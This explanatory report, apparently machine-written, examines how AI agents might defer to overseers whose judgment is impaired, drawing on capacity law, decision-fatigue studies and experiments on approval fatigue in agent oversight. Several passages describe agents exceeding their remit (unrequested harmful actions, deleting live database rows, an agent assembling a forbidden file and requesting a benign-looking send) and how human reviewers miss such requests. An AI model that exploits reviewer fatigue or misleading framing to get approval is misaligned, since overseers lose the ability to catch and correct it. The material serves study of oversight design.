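# How AI agents should defer to a human overseer whose capacity to decide is impaired or fluctuating

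## What does it mean for an overseer's capacity to be impaired?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that acts for someone by doing things such as running commands on a computer, sending messages, booking appointments and paying for things. Agents make mistakes, so developers keep a human in a position to approve, correct or stop them. Most schemes for this oversight assume that the human is fit to decide, which is often true. But people also work through the night, take medicines that cloud their thinking, fall ill, and may develop dementia in old age. If an agent keeps sending them questions in the usual way, the quality of their answers will vary. Whether the agent should ask fewer and simpler questions depends on whose decisions these are and on how the overseer's ability to make them is impaired.

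Agents of this kind have reached ordinary households. In September 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents inside ChatGPT, for subscribers paying $100 a month. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company opened them to the $20 plan on 2 December. Depending on which accounts its user has connected, a Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases without waiting for an instruction.

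### Two people and their agents

This section uses two invented cases. In the first, Joan is 74, retired, and lives alone in England. She has early Alzheimer's disease. She follows conversation well but has trouble following long letters, and she thinks most clearly in mid-morning. Her agent has access to her bank account, email and calendar, and it pays her bills and books her appointments.

Marek is an engineer at a company that runs the patient-records system for a group of hospitals. It is 4 a.m., the seventh hour of his night shift, and a disk is nearly full. His agent proposes one command after another to free up space, and each needs his approval. Most are harmless, but one would delete a directory that may hold the only copy of last night's backup.

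The principal is whoever an agent acts for, and the overseer is the person who can approve, correct or stop it. Joan is both, while Marek is only an overseer because his agent acts for the company. An agent defers when it leaves a decision to a human, or when it follows the human's decision against its own estimate. Joan's agent defers in the first sense when it asks her whether to renew a contract, and in the second when it renews the contract on her instruction despite rating it poor value.

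AI agents usually defer to a human through an approval prompt, a request that the human allow or refuse a proposed action. ChatGPT Wallet, the payment feature for Dots, has a typical one. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) describes the steps. The user looks over the items, the total and the card, then confirms with a face or fingerprint scan, and the approval leaves a record of what the user allowed. The scan confirms who is approving, but not whether that person took in the total.

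### A right and a duty

When Joan answers her agent, she is deciding about her own life, and she has a right to do that even if she decides badly. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, nobody may treat a person as unable to decide merely because the decision is unwise. *Mental capacity for care providers* (Ruck Keene, Butler-Cole and colleagues, 2026) restates this principle in its guidance for care homes. For example, Joan is entitled to stay with an expensive internet provider because she likes the people on its helpline.

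Marek has no comparable right to approve deletions. Checking the agent is a duty he owes to his employer and to the patients whose records are on the disk. If he is too tired to do it, a fresh colleague should take over, and Marek loses nothing that was his. Joan does lose something when a decision is taken away from her, even if the outcome improves. The two roles therefore need different standards, because Marek's approvals are good to the extent that they let sound commands through and catch bad ones, while Joan's answer has some value simply because it is hers.

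The role depends on the decision, and one person can hold both roles. When Joan's agent asks whether to renew her car insurance, the answer involves whether she still drives, which also affects other people on the road.

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a three-day workshop of thirty experts in Valencia, gives a working account of what an overseer needs to carry out the duty. Being nominally "in the loop" is not enough. The responsible person must have enough causal power to intervene, enough access to information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures for escalating or contesting what the agent did. The list does not include alertness. At 4 a.m. Marek has the keyboard, the logs, the authority and the procedures, but he may not be alert enough to use them.

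### Capacity for one decision at one time

Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time, rather than a general grade of mental fitness. A person can have it for everyday matters but lack it for more complicated ones, such as moving into a care home (the mental health charity Mind's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*). A lack of capacity can also be temporary (Coventry City Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*).

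English law judges capacity by a functional test, so called because it looks at what the person can do with the decision in hand. A diagnosis alone settles nothing. The wording is in section 3 of the Act, under *Part 1 Persons who lack capacity*. A person is unable to make a decision if they are unable to do any one of four things:

1. understand the information relevant to the decision;
2. retain that information;
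3. use or weigh it as part of the process of deciding;
4. communicate the decision, by talking, signing or any other means.

Suppose Joan's internet provider raises her monthly bill from £32 to £41, with payment due on the 14th. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a similar advertised use, in which a Dot watches an internet bill, flags a price rise and looks for a better deal. To have the capacity to decide whether to switch provider, Joan must understand that the same service now costs £9 more a month, remember this long enough to answer, weigh the £9 against the trouble of switching, and communicate her answer, if only by tapping the screen.

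Two further provisions make the test easier to pass than the list alone suggests. Joan counts as understanding if she can follow an explanation suited to her circumstances, in simple language or with pictures. Retaining the information only briefly does not rule her out, even if she will have forgotten the bill by lunchtime. A third provision specifies that the relevant information includes the foreseeable consequences of deciding either way and of failing to decide, so an agent that asks Joan about the bill has to tell her what will happen if she does not reply.

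An agent may send its overseer dozens of prompts a week, and testing capacity before each one would be unreasonable. The law doesn't require that even of care homes. Ruck Keene and colleagues distinguish considering capacity from formally recording a finding about it. Good care staff consider capacity informally all day by watching for signs that someone is struggling. A formal record is needed only when the decision is specific and significant and there is a reasonable ground for doubt. Choosing breakfast doesn't require one, even if the person has a significant cognitive impairment. Courts likewise look at clusters of decisions, such as care, residence or contact with others, rather than at individual acts like brushing teeth. By analogy, the sensible unit for Joan's agent is something like "household bills".

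The guidance adds a caveat, important for automation, that a choice that looks routine can be especially important for a particular person, as when someone with a serious health condition orders a takeaway containing a food known to make it worse. Joan's £9 is a small matter unless the pendant she presses to call for help after a fall uses the same line.

The functional test fits Marek badly. If someone woke him properly and asked him what the deletion command does, he would probably explain it well, weigh the risk and refuse, so he has the capacity to decide. But nobody asks him, and at 4 a.m. he may press "approve" without having read the line. The test sets a threshold for a person who is paying attention to a question, whereas tiredness comes in degrees and mostly affects attention itself. For someone in Marek's role, the useful measure is how likely he is, at this hour and after this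 many prompts, to catch a command he ought to refuse.

### How capacity fails over time

Impairments differ in their course as well as their depth, and an agent's options depend heavily on the course.

Some losses of capacity last only hours. The main causes are fatigue and lack of sleep, as in Marek's case. Sleep restores his capacity, and an agent can roughly tell from the shift rota when he is at risk, without assessing him directly. The agent can wait until he has slept, if the decision allows it, or hand the decision to someone who is rested.

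Other people have fluctuating capacity, meaning that they can make a given decision at some times and not at others. Delirium, a state of acute confusion often caused by an infection, an operation or a drug, can lift and return within a day. Bipolar disorder brings episodes of mania and depression that last for weeks or months, with well periods between them. A strong painkiller can cloud a person's thinking for some hours after each dose. *Fluctuating capacity*, a review of the case law, calls it "a not uncommon clinical problem", but the Court of Protection, which hears capacity cases in England and Wales, first addressed it specifically in 2019. Waiting may work here too, but often nobody can tell how long the wait will be. A decision made in one state can also conflict with a decision made in the other, a difficulty that Marek's tiredness does not raise. Jenkins and colleagues make a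 related point, that the same authorisation may carry different weight from one day to the next, even for an apparently identical task.

Capacity can also decline progressively, as in Alzheimer's disease. Joan has better and worse hours, but her capacity is falling over the years, so if her agent puts off a question about her wishes until next year, she will be less able to answer it. Delay therefore harms her, although it helps Marek. Ruck Keene and colleagues advise care homes to reassess a person's capacity when their condition changes significantly, when new information emerges or when a new significant decision arises, but not merely because time has passed.

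The same person can have more than one of these courses at once. Dementia makes delirium more likely, so a urinary infection could leave Joan badly confused for a week before she largely returns to how she was. An agent that mistook that week's confusion for a worsening of her dementia might stop asking her about decisions she could make again.

### What the agent can vary

An agent can't restore Joan's memory or Marek's lost sleep, but it can change five things about how it asks them for decisions: how many decisions it brings to them, how it words each one and how many options it offers, when it asks, what happens by default if they don't answer, and whether it asks someone else. Joan's internet bill shows the effect of each change.

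Joan has eleven regular payments a month. Her agent could ask about all of them, or it could reduce the number of questions by paying the ten that look normal and asking only about the internet bill. That one question would get more of her attention, but one of the ten payments is a £6 magazine subscription that she would have cancelled if anyone had mentioned it. Commercial agents may well move towards asking less. OpenAI has Wallet users approve every purchase today, but according to Constantin, it expects them to eventually hand purchases over entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. With a £50 limit on household bills, the agent would also pay the higher internet bill without asking, and Joan would never learn that the price had risen.

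Next, the agent has to choose the wording and which options to include. It could forward the provider's two-page letter, which offers six new tariffs, or it could write: "Your internet now costs £9 more each month. Shall I pay it, or look for something cheaper?" Joan can answer the short version, and under section 3 her understanding of it counts. But by sending it, the agent would also be choosing not to tell her that a new provider might interrupt the line her alarm pendant uses.

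Timing seems the least intrusive of the five. If the agent notices the bill at 9 p.m. on the 9th, waiting until ten the next morning does no harm and lets it ask Joan when she is at her best. Waiting past the 14th for a really good day would cost her a late fee. An agent serving a seller's interests could also use its knowledge of her hours to ask when she is most likely to say yes.

When Joan doesn't reply, the agent follows its default, and this will happen often because she forgets messages. If the default is to pay, the line stays on, but the price rise goes through without her agreement. If the default is not to pay, the agent respects her lack of consent, but after some weeks the provider cuts off the line and her pendant stops working.

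Finally, the agent can ask another person. Joan may have given her daughter a lasting power of attorney, the English document by which someone appoints another person to decide for them. Ruck Keene and colleagues warn that a power over property and financial affairs gives no authority over health and welfare, and vice versa, so the daughter might be entitled to decide about the internet bill but not about the hospital appointment that the same agent is booking. Asking her also reveals Joan's spending to her, which Joan may not want. The daughter's own judgment may also be impaired if she reads the prompt at midnight after a day's work.

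Marek's agent can make the same five adjustments. It could run read-only commands without asking him, so that the request to approve the deletion stands out. It could say plainly that the directory may hold the only backup. It could delay the deletion until the day shift arrives at seven, treat silence as refusal, or page a second engineer. If the disk will be full by five, waiting until seven will take the hospitals' records offline.

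### Where the unasked decisions go

None of these adjustments reduces the number of decisions to be made. If the agent doesn't raise a decision with the overseer, the agent makes it, someone else makes it, or no one does. The agent kept the magazine subscription, and the daughter settled the bill. If the agent had stayed silent with "do not pay" as its default, no one would have decided, and the line would still have been cut off. Simplifying a question also moves decisions away from the overseer, but less visibly. When the agent reduces six tariffs to a choice between paying and looking elsewhere, it has already decided which options the overseer will consider.

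Marek judges such a transfer by whether errors still come to light, which raises an obvious worry about letting an agent decide which of its own commands should be checked. Joan thinks a more competent decider may still be the wrong one. Having the agent ask about everything would not resolve either concern. Jenkins and colleagues expect that requiring explicit consent for every step would fail as cookie banners did, by training people to click. They leave open where an agent should set its threshold for asking.

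*Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* (2026) proposes dividing the work in advance, so that the language model interprets unclear situations and makes proposals, conventional software enforces permissions, and people keep consequential judgement and consent. Leaving consent to people is reasonable as long as someone is able to give it, but Joan's ability to do so is in doubt. Someone must also decide which of her eleven payments are consequential. If the agent sorts them, it has already made a decision before any person sees a payment.

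## Do people decide worse after many decisions?

Decision fatigue, the hypothesis that making many decisions worsens the later ones, is a common argument for asking people less often, but it has held up poorly since a study of Israeli judges made it famous. If the hypothesis is true, each question Joan's agent asks at breakfast makes her answer at lunch a little less reliable, and Marek's fortieth approval is less reliable than his first even when he has slept well. The most careful field test found no effect over a working day. There is much better evidence that people make mistakes when they have lost sleep or spent a long time watching for something rare.

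### The parole judges

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) covers 1,112 rulings that eight judges made over 50 days on two Israeli parole boards. Each judge decided between 14 and 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and stopped for a late-morning snack and for lunch, which divided the day into three sessions. Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session. The rate fell to nearly zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65% after the break.

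Danziger and colleagues explained the fall by suggesting that refusing is the easier decision. It leaves the prisoner where he is and takes less work. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average, against 5.2 for refusals, and their written verdicts were nearly twice as long. The fall remained after controlling for the severity of the crime, time served, earlier prison terms and whether the prisoner had a rehabilitation plan. But the study did not measure how tired the judges were, and it could not separate the effect of resting from the effect of eating. The drop to zero also depends on a small number of cases, because only a few sessions ran long enough to reach the last positions. When the analysis includes 80% of the cases in each session instead of 95%, the fall is about 45 percentage points.

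The board members seem not to have noticed the pattern in their decisions. When the researchers described three possible patterns to sixteen of them, fifteen answered that the order of cases made no difference, and nobody picked the pattern in the data. So if the effect is real, an agent probably could not detect it by asking its overseer.

### Case order and time planning

The first objection was that the order of cases was not random. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and reported that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session. These prisoners win parole less often, so the parole rate would fall during a session even if the judges never tired. Danziger's team replied that the fall remained after they controlled for whether prisoners had a lawyer. However, Glöckner (2016) points out in *The irrational hungry judge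 effect revisited* that they did not report whether the fall remained as large.

Glöckner's own objection concerns time planning. A judge who makes no errors and hears cases in random order may want to eat after about an hour. If the next case looks long, perhaps because the file is thick, she eats first. Granting a request takes longer than refusing one, so she is more likely to grant the requests she puts off.

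Glöckner simulated this judge, assuming that 36 of every 100 cases merit a favourable ruling. With five minutes left before the break, she could still finish 12% of the favourable cases and 46% of the unfavourable ones. That leaves about 4 of the 36 and 29 of the 64, so about 13% of the cases she can still finish are favourable. The postponed cases come first after the break, which pushes the share of favourable rulings back up. The simulation includes no fatigue, yet its curve looks much like the real one.

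The simulation only partly matches the data. Its rate starts at about 45% rather than 65%, and the explanation does not easily account for the first case of the morning, which also received a favorable ruling unusually often. It also requires judges to have some foresight about upcoming cases, but Danziger and colleagues report that judges learned the details of a case only when the prisoner appeared. Allowing for this, Glöckner estimates that planning could account for a drop of 15 to 45 points.

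In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (2025), Meier, Levav and colleagues, who include two of the original researchers, analysed 804 further rulings from the same parole system. The share of favourable rulings again fell over a session, but less steeply, from about 60% to about 30%. As the critics had suspected, prisoners who came later in a session were less likely to have a lawyer. However, the other eleven characteristics that the team checked did not vary with position in the session, and the fall remained when they analysed prisoners with and without lawyers separately. They also tested several of Glöckner's predictions and found little sign that time planning was the main cause.

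This answers the objection about lawyers fairly well, but the effect is much smaller. It answers the objection about planning less completely, because the judges still chose when to stop. The two papers also describe the order of cases differently. In the 2011 paper, the order depended on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, but officials told the later team that the prison service had set it at random, though traffic disrupted it somewhat.

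Even if parole approvals do fall over a run of cases, making decisions may not be the cause. Meier and colleagues list hunger, mood and general tiredness as other possible causes and do not try to choose between them. They do provide evidence that the late refusals were worse decisions, not just different ones. If case order was as good as random, raising a prisoner's chance of parole by one percentage point lowered the chance of a return to prison by about 0.6 percentage points.

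### The theory of a limited resource

Danziger and colleagues drew on the theory of ego depletion. The theory holds that self-control and effortful choice use up a limited mental resource, and that people who run low on it fall back on whatever is easiest. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (Choudhury and Saravanan, 2026) traces the idea of decision fatigue to this theory. One of its examples is a study of German car buyers, who accepted more of the manufacturer's default options after making a series of complicated choices.

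In a typical laboratory test, one group does a task that demands self-control while another does an easy version, and then both do a second demanding task. Researchers express the effect as *d*, the difference between the groups' averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Glöckner cites a replication in which 23 laboratories tested 2,142 people and found *d* = 0.04. In 2021, Kathleen Vohs and colleagues published another, in which 36 laboratories tested 3,531 people and found *d* = 0.06. Neither result is statistically distinguishable from zero. By Glöckner's conversion, the original fall in parole rates corresponds to a *d* of about 1.96, nearly fifty times the effect in the first replication.

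The replications tested a few minutes of self-control in a laboratory, which only weakly resembles a day of deciding cases in court, so they do not rule out an effect in the workplace. But they do remove much of the reason to expect one. Choudhury and Saravanan note that newer theories describe a shift in motivation and attention rather than a resource that runs out. If those theories are right, someone who has made many decisions could still make the effort for one that obviously matters.

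### The Swedish telephone nurses

Testing decision fatigue at work requires tired and fresh people who face similar cases at the same time. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, found these conditions at 1177, the Swedish medical advice line. Specialist nurses there answer one call after another and rate how urgently each patient needs to be seen, on a five-level scale from "wait" to "immediately". Calls go to nurses in a practically random order, so nurses can't choose to take the hard ones when they are fresh.

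The study was a registered report, which means the journal accepted the plan before the researchers had access to the data. They developed the plan using 203,100 earlier judgments and then applied it to 231,076 new calls, handled by 174 nurses. Two members of the team had reported decision fatigue in orthopaedic surgeons, who scheduled an operation for about 40% of the first patients in a half-day shift but only about 20% of the last. The new study had a good chance of detecting an effect half that size.

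The team predicted that tired nurses would more often choose their personal default, the rating each nurse most often gives that kind of complaint. The team also expected tired nurses to give higher urgency ratings on average, because sending a patient to be seen is safe and saves further questioning.

They tested both predictions in two comparisons. The first compared morning and afternoon nurses in the early afternoon, when their shifts overlap and they take calls from the same queue. By then the morning nurses had worked for 6.5 hours and handled about 26 calls on average, while the afternoon nurses had worked for just over half an hour and handled about four. The second compared calls before and after a break of 8 to 40 minutes, with at least five calls in close succession on each side of the break.

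| Comparison | Predicted sign of fatigue | Estimated effect (95% interval) | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning v. afternoon shift | More personal defaults | Odds ratio 1.07 (0.94 to 1.20) | about 67 |
| Morning v. afternoon shift | Higher urgency | *d* = 0.05 (0.00 to 0.10) | about 22 |
| Before v. after a break | More personal defaults | Odds ratio 0.91 (0.77 to 1.06) | about 26 |
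| Before v. after a break | Higher urgency | *d* = −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.02) | about 48 |

A Bayes factor of 22 for no effect means that these data are 22 times more likely if fatigue makes no difference than if it has an effect in the predicted direction. It does not mean that the odds against decision fatigue are 22 to 1, because those also depend on what one believed before. Someone who began with even odds should now be about 96% confident that there is no effect, while someone who began at 10 to 1 in favour of decision fatigue should now be about 31% confident that it exists.

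The factor also depends on how large an effect the losing hypothesis allows for. Andersson and colleagues used a very wide range, which treats even differences of several points on the five-level scale as plausible. A hypothesis that allows for such a wide range does badly when the true effect is tiny. If it had predicted differences of around 0.2 points, the urgency comparison between shifts, which has the smallest factor of the four, would have been roughly undecided.

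The intervals are therefore a better guide than the factors. The morning nurses rated calls 0.07 points more urgent on average, and the upper end of the interval is about 0.15 points. At the upper end of the interval for personal defaults, a nurse who normally picks her usual rating half the time would pick it 55% of the time when tired. An effect of this size is possible, but it would hardly matter to an agent deciding whether to ask another question.

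The study covered nurses in only one organisation, where software guided their questions and may have kept their judgments steady. The researchers did not ask the nurses how tired they felt. They inferred breaks from gaps between calls, so some "breaks" may have been paperwork. They also did not check whether the ratings were right, so tired nurses could have overrated some calls and underrated others without changing the average.

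### Why other studies find a pattern

In the same Swedish data, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning, 19.3% at six in the evening and 21.1% at midnight. This rise looks very much like decision fatigue, but Andersson and colleagues put little weight on it because the callers change over the day. For example, once the local clinics have closed, people with minor complaints may wait until morning, while people with chest pain still ring. The difference largely disappears when nurses from two shifts take calls from the same queue.

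Most studies that report decision fatigue have no such comparison. In *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions*, Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024) analysed 262,456 consultations by 2,909 Australian GPs. They predicted that as the day went on, doctors would prescribe more of the drugs that patients ask for and fewer preventive drugs, which take some explaining. For every 15 additional patients, the odds of an antibiotic prescription rose by about 9%. The odds fell by about a fifth for statins, which lower cholesterol, and by a quarter for osteoporosis drugs. Opioid prescriptions did not change. Prescriptions of benzodiazepines, a group of sedatives, were predicted to rise but fell, although this did not recur in a second set of years.

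Prescribing therefore changed as predicted for three of the five drug groups, in a very large sample. But patients' appointment times are not random. If people book routine reviews for the morning, while those who wake up with a fever take the slots left in the afternoon, antibiotic prescribing will rise and statin prescribing will fall during the day even if doctors' decision-making stays the same. Maier and colleagues adjusted for factors including patients' age, sex and whether they were new to the practice, but not for the reason they had come.

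In *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians*, Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues (2026) studied an even larger sample of about two million consultations in the Israeli army. Doctors granted sick leave in 12.4% of consultations at eight in the morning and 8.0% at four in the afternoon. Emergency referrals rose from 2.3% to 3.0%, with a dip after lunch. Antibiotics for colds and similar infections and X-rays for back pain showed no consistent trend, although the team had chosen both measures because earlier work suggested they were sensitive to fatigue. The analysis accounted for differences between doctors but not between the patients who came at different hours. Soldiers who wake up too ill to work presumably go to the clinic in the morning, which could partly explain the fall in sick leave.

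Gutman and colleagues interpret the fall in sick leave as a sign of fatigue, arguing that refusing it suits the army and spares the doctor a difficult decision. If sick leave had risen, a researcher could have argued just as easily that tired doctors give in to requests. This analytic freedom is a problem because researchers who can choose the outcome, the measure of fatigue and the direction that counts as support after seeing the data will usually find a result that fits their hypothesis.

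In the Swedish study, Andersson and colleagues deliberately made no prediction about the length of calls. Calls were slightly longer before a break than after it, but slightly shorter among morning nurses than among the fresher afternoon nurses. Either result alone could have been interpreted as decision fatigue, since a tired nurse might think more slowly or might take shortcuts.

In *Decision fatigue in hospital medicine*, Kruer, Boyd and colleagues (2025) looked for fatigue over a run of workdays instead of within a single day. They followed 43 hospital doctors over 1,306 workdays and counted events that might reflect poor decisions, such as prescribing a laxative with a drug for diarrhoea. These events were no more common late in a run of workdays than at its start, but they were more common on days with more patients. Each additional patient raised the odds of at least one event by 10.7%.

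Much of that could be arithmetic rather than an effect of workload on judgment, because each patient is another chance for something to go wrong. The doctors had a median load of 13 patients and no event on 77% of days, which is what a fixed risk of about 2% per patient would produce. At that risk, a fourteenth patient would raise the odds of at least one event by about 9%, even if the doctor treated everyone equally well.

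The results from courts are also mixed. Choudhury and Saravanan's review includes a study of 39,157 pretrial release decisions, in which the effects were small and inconsistent. Very little of the effect remained in the studies that best separated the decision-maker's fatigue from the mix of cases, though this doesn't prove that doctors and judges decide equally well all day.

### Sleep loss and long watches

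The effects of sleep loss, which grow with hours awake, are much better established than decision fatigue, which is supposed to grow with the number of decisions. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Julian Lim and David Dinges pooled 70 articles on people who had gone without sleep for up to two days. Sleep loss had its largest effect, about 0.78 standard deviations, on lapses in simple attention, such as failing to respond promptly to a signal. Its effect on the accuracy of reasoning was about 0.13 standard deviations and not statistically significant. A sleepless person who is concentrating on a problem may therefore reason nearly as well as usual, but is much more likely to miss something.

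In 1997, Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid compared volunteers' hand-eye coordination during a long period awake with their coordination on another occasion as they drank alcohol. After 17 hours awake, the volunteers did about as badly as with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%. After 24 hours, they did about as badly as with 0.10%, which is above the legal limit for driving in England.

People watching for rare signals tend to miss a larger share of them as time on the task grows, an effect called the vigilance decrement. It can affect people who are fully rested and have made almost no decisions. Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in 1948, in research prompted by the work of wartime radar operators. His volunteers watched a pointer that moved around a dial in regular steps and occasionally jumped two steps at once. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 25% in the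 second, and their performance changed little after that. The size of the decline varies with the task, so these figures do not directly apply to someone checking an agent's commands.

Still, Marek's job on the night shift is closer to watching Mackworth's dial than to answering calls at 1177. A nurse talks to each patient for several minutes and has to work out a rating, whereas Marek sees commands that are nearly all harmless and can approve each one without thinking. The Swedish result is therefore weak evidence that he will stay alert. It is not evidence about the effects of sleepiness either, because Andersson and colleagues compared calls taken close together in time to keep sleepiness from distorting the result.

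### Forty decisions or twenty hours awake

An agent that knows only that its overseer has made forty decisions today can infer very little about how good the next one will be. The morning nurses had handled about 26 demanding calls, and their judgments were hardly distinguishable from those of colleagues who had just arrived. Forty is somewhat beyond that range. The Australian data extend to forty patients a day, but the effect of the doctor's tiredness can't be separated from that of the mix of patients. An agent may have other reasons to ask less, such as saving the overseer's time, but the count alone doesn't justify taking a decision away from them.

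These studies tested working professionals, so it is less certain how they apply to Joan. Someone with Alzheimer's disease may well tire sooner. Her agent would do better to watch her replies for signs of tiredness, such as asking for the same explanation twice, than to apply a limit on the number of questions, because nobody has tested such a limit on people like her.

"Awake for twenty hours" is much more informative. If Marek got up at eight yesterday morning and hasn't napped, he reaches twenty hours at 4 a.m., between the two points on Dawson and Reid's scale. His agent should expect him to overlook things more than to reason badly, so asking him directly about the backup is safer than adding it to a list. But fewer or clearer prompts would not make him less sleepy, so someone rested should still decide about the deletion if possible.

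A counter that started at zero when the overseer's shift began at 9 p.m. would have missed the thirteen hours he had already been awake. The rota shows when he started work but not when he got up, so the agent may have to ask him.

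## Do people stop checking an AI agent's requests?

People who oversee AI agents approve almost everything the agents ask for, and when dangerous requests are rare, most overseers approve those too. People usually call this approval fatigue, the habit of approving prompts without examining them as the number of prompts grows. It differs from decision fatigue in that the reviewer may barely be deciding. In the largest experiment so far, reviewers got worse as the number of prompts increased, but most missed the dangerous request even when it came near the start.

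### One dangerous command per session

Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent that writes software and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. In auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, checks the riskier actions in the user's place and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment comparing the two kinds of check.

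The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and they worked in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran in either case.

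The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused only six commands that the classifier let through, so requiring both to approve would have stopped 943, hardly more than the classifier alone.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

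### How much of this is fatigue?

Testers were a poor safeguard even early in a session, when only 17% refused the dangerous command. If every tester had refused at that rate, about 874 would still have approved the command, compared with the 910 who did. On these figures, the decline over a session accounts for only about 36 of the 910 misses, or 4%. The decline matters more for testers deep into a session, whose chance of refusing had dropped by more than two-thirds.

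The decline may not be entirely due to the prompts either. Anthropic does not say whether it randomised how far into a session the dangerous command appeared. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. If so, the decline partly reflects differences between testers.

On the other hand, some of the early misses could be a slower kind of fatigue. A tester who has clicked "approve" for months brings that habit to the first prompt of the day, and a night's sleep would not break it. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default.

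### Testers with nothing to lose

The testers had no stake in the code. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, which is sensible when a mistake does no harm. Some testers may have granted permission more readily for this reason. Programmers protecting their own work would probably catch more than 13.6%, although nobody has run the same test on them.

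Anthropic also sells the product, and it reports that business customers who adopt auto mode produce about 25% more finished code changes. The study used the kind of commands that Anthropic designed the classifier to block. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so the study can't fully show whether they recognized danger or were just suspicious in general. Commenting on the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the outside developer Willison (2026) accepts that constantly asking people to confirm actions does not keep them safe, but points out that the classifier still let 11% through.

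Figures from ordinary use support the same conclusion, though they have their own weaknesses. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but that alone proves little because most commands are harmless. If one in fifty deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 98%. Stronger evidence is that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had turned on automatic approval.

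Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But an AI model graded the harm, the sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share data, and users had chosen their own mode. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions, so more flags for trivial reasons in auto mode would lower its percentage even if the amount of serious harm stayed the same.

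Some users may check an agent's work by watching it and stepping in when it goes wrong, rather than by reviewing each request. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often, but also interrupted the agent more often. Approval rates do not measure this kind of oversight.

### Rare dangers and uninformative prompts

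Reviewers did much better in two smaller experiments, where bad requests were common.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Bad requests per person | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | 1 in a whole session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

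The pattern fits the research on watching for rare signals, but it is only suggestive, because the experiments also differed in their reviewers and in what counted as a bad request. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), participants supervised a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The bad requests were actions nobody had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. These are much closer than a destructive command to what Joan's agent might propose.

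*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the wording of the prompt was part of the problem. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name looks ordinary, so even an alert reviewer has no reason to refuse.

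Four groups of 20 people decided whether to approve an AI agent's requests, and each group saw a different version of the prompt. With a short description of the action, people approved 55.0% of unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action lowered this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps lowered it to 32.5%. When the prompt arranged the same facts around a plain statement of what the action would do, people approved 24.2%. This last drop could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the effect runs from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. People took about twice as long with the fuller prompts as with the short description, and they refused slightly more legitimate requests.

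No one made more than twelve decisions after the practice rounds, so the number of prompts people had already seen is very unlikely to explain the 55%. A prompt that mentioned the backup would therefore help Marek at any hour, not only at 4 a.m.

### Would fewer, larger decisions get more scrutiny?

Claude Code sometimes presents a plan for a whole task before starting. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of requests for single actions. This fits the idea that people pay more attention when an agent brings them fewer, larger decisions.

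Users may also reject plans more often than single commands because plans contain more steps. If a user objects to 3% of steps, at random, a sixteen-step plan has a 39% chance of containing at least one that the user objects to (1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39), even if the user examines each step no more closely than a single command. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, because none has been done yet. Plans involve matters of taste as well as safety, so many rejections may mean only "do it another way". To measure scrutiny, a researcher would have to hide a dangerous step in a plan and see who noticed, whereas Anthropic's study planted its commands in single prompts.

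Yan's experiment tested more directly whether people check requests more carefully when they get fewer of them, and it showed no visible improvement. One group had to approve or refuse each of 18 actions. For a second group, an AI model let eight harmless actions through without asking, which left ten prompts, including all seven for unrequested actions. The second group approved 46.1% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40.3% in the first group.

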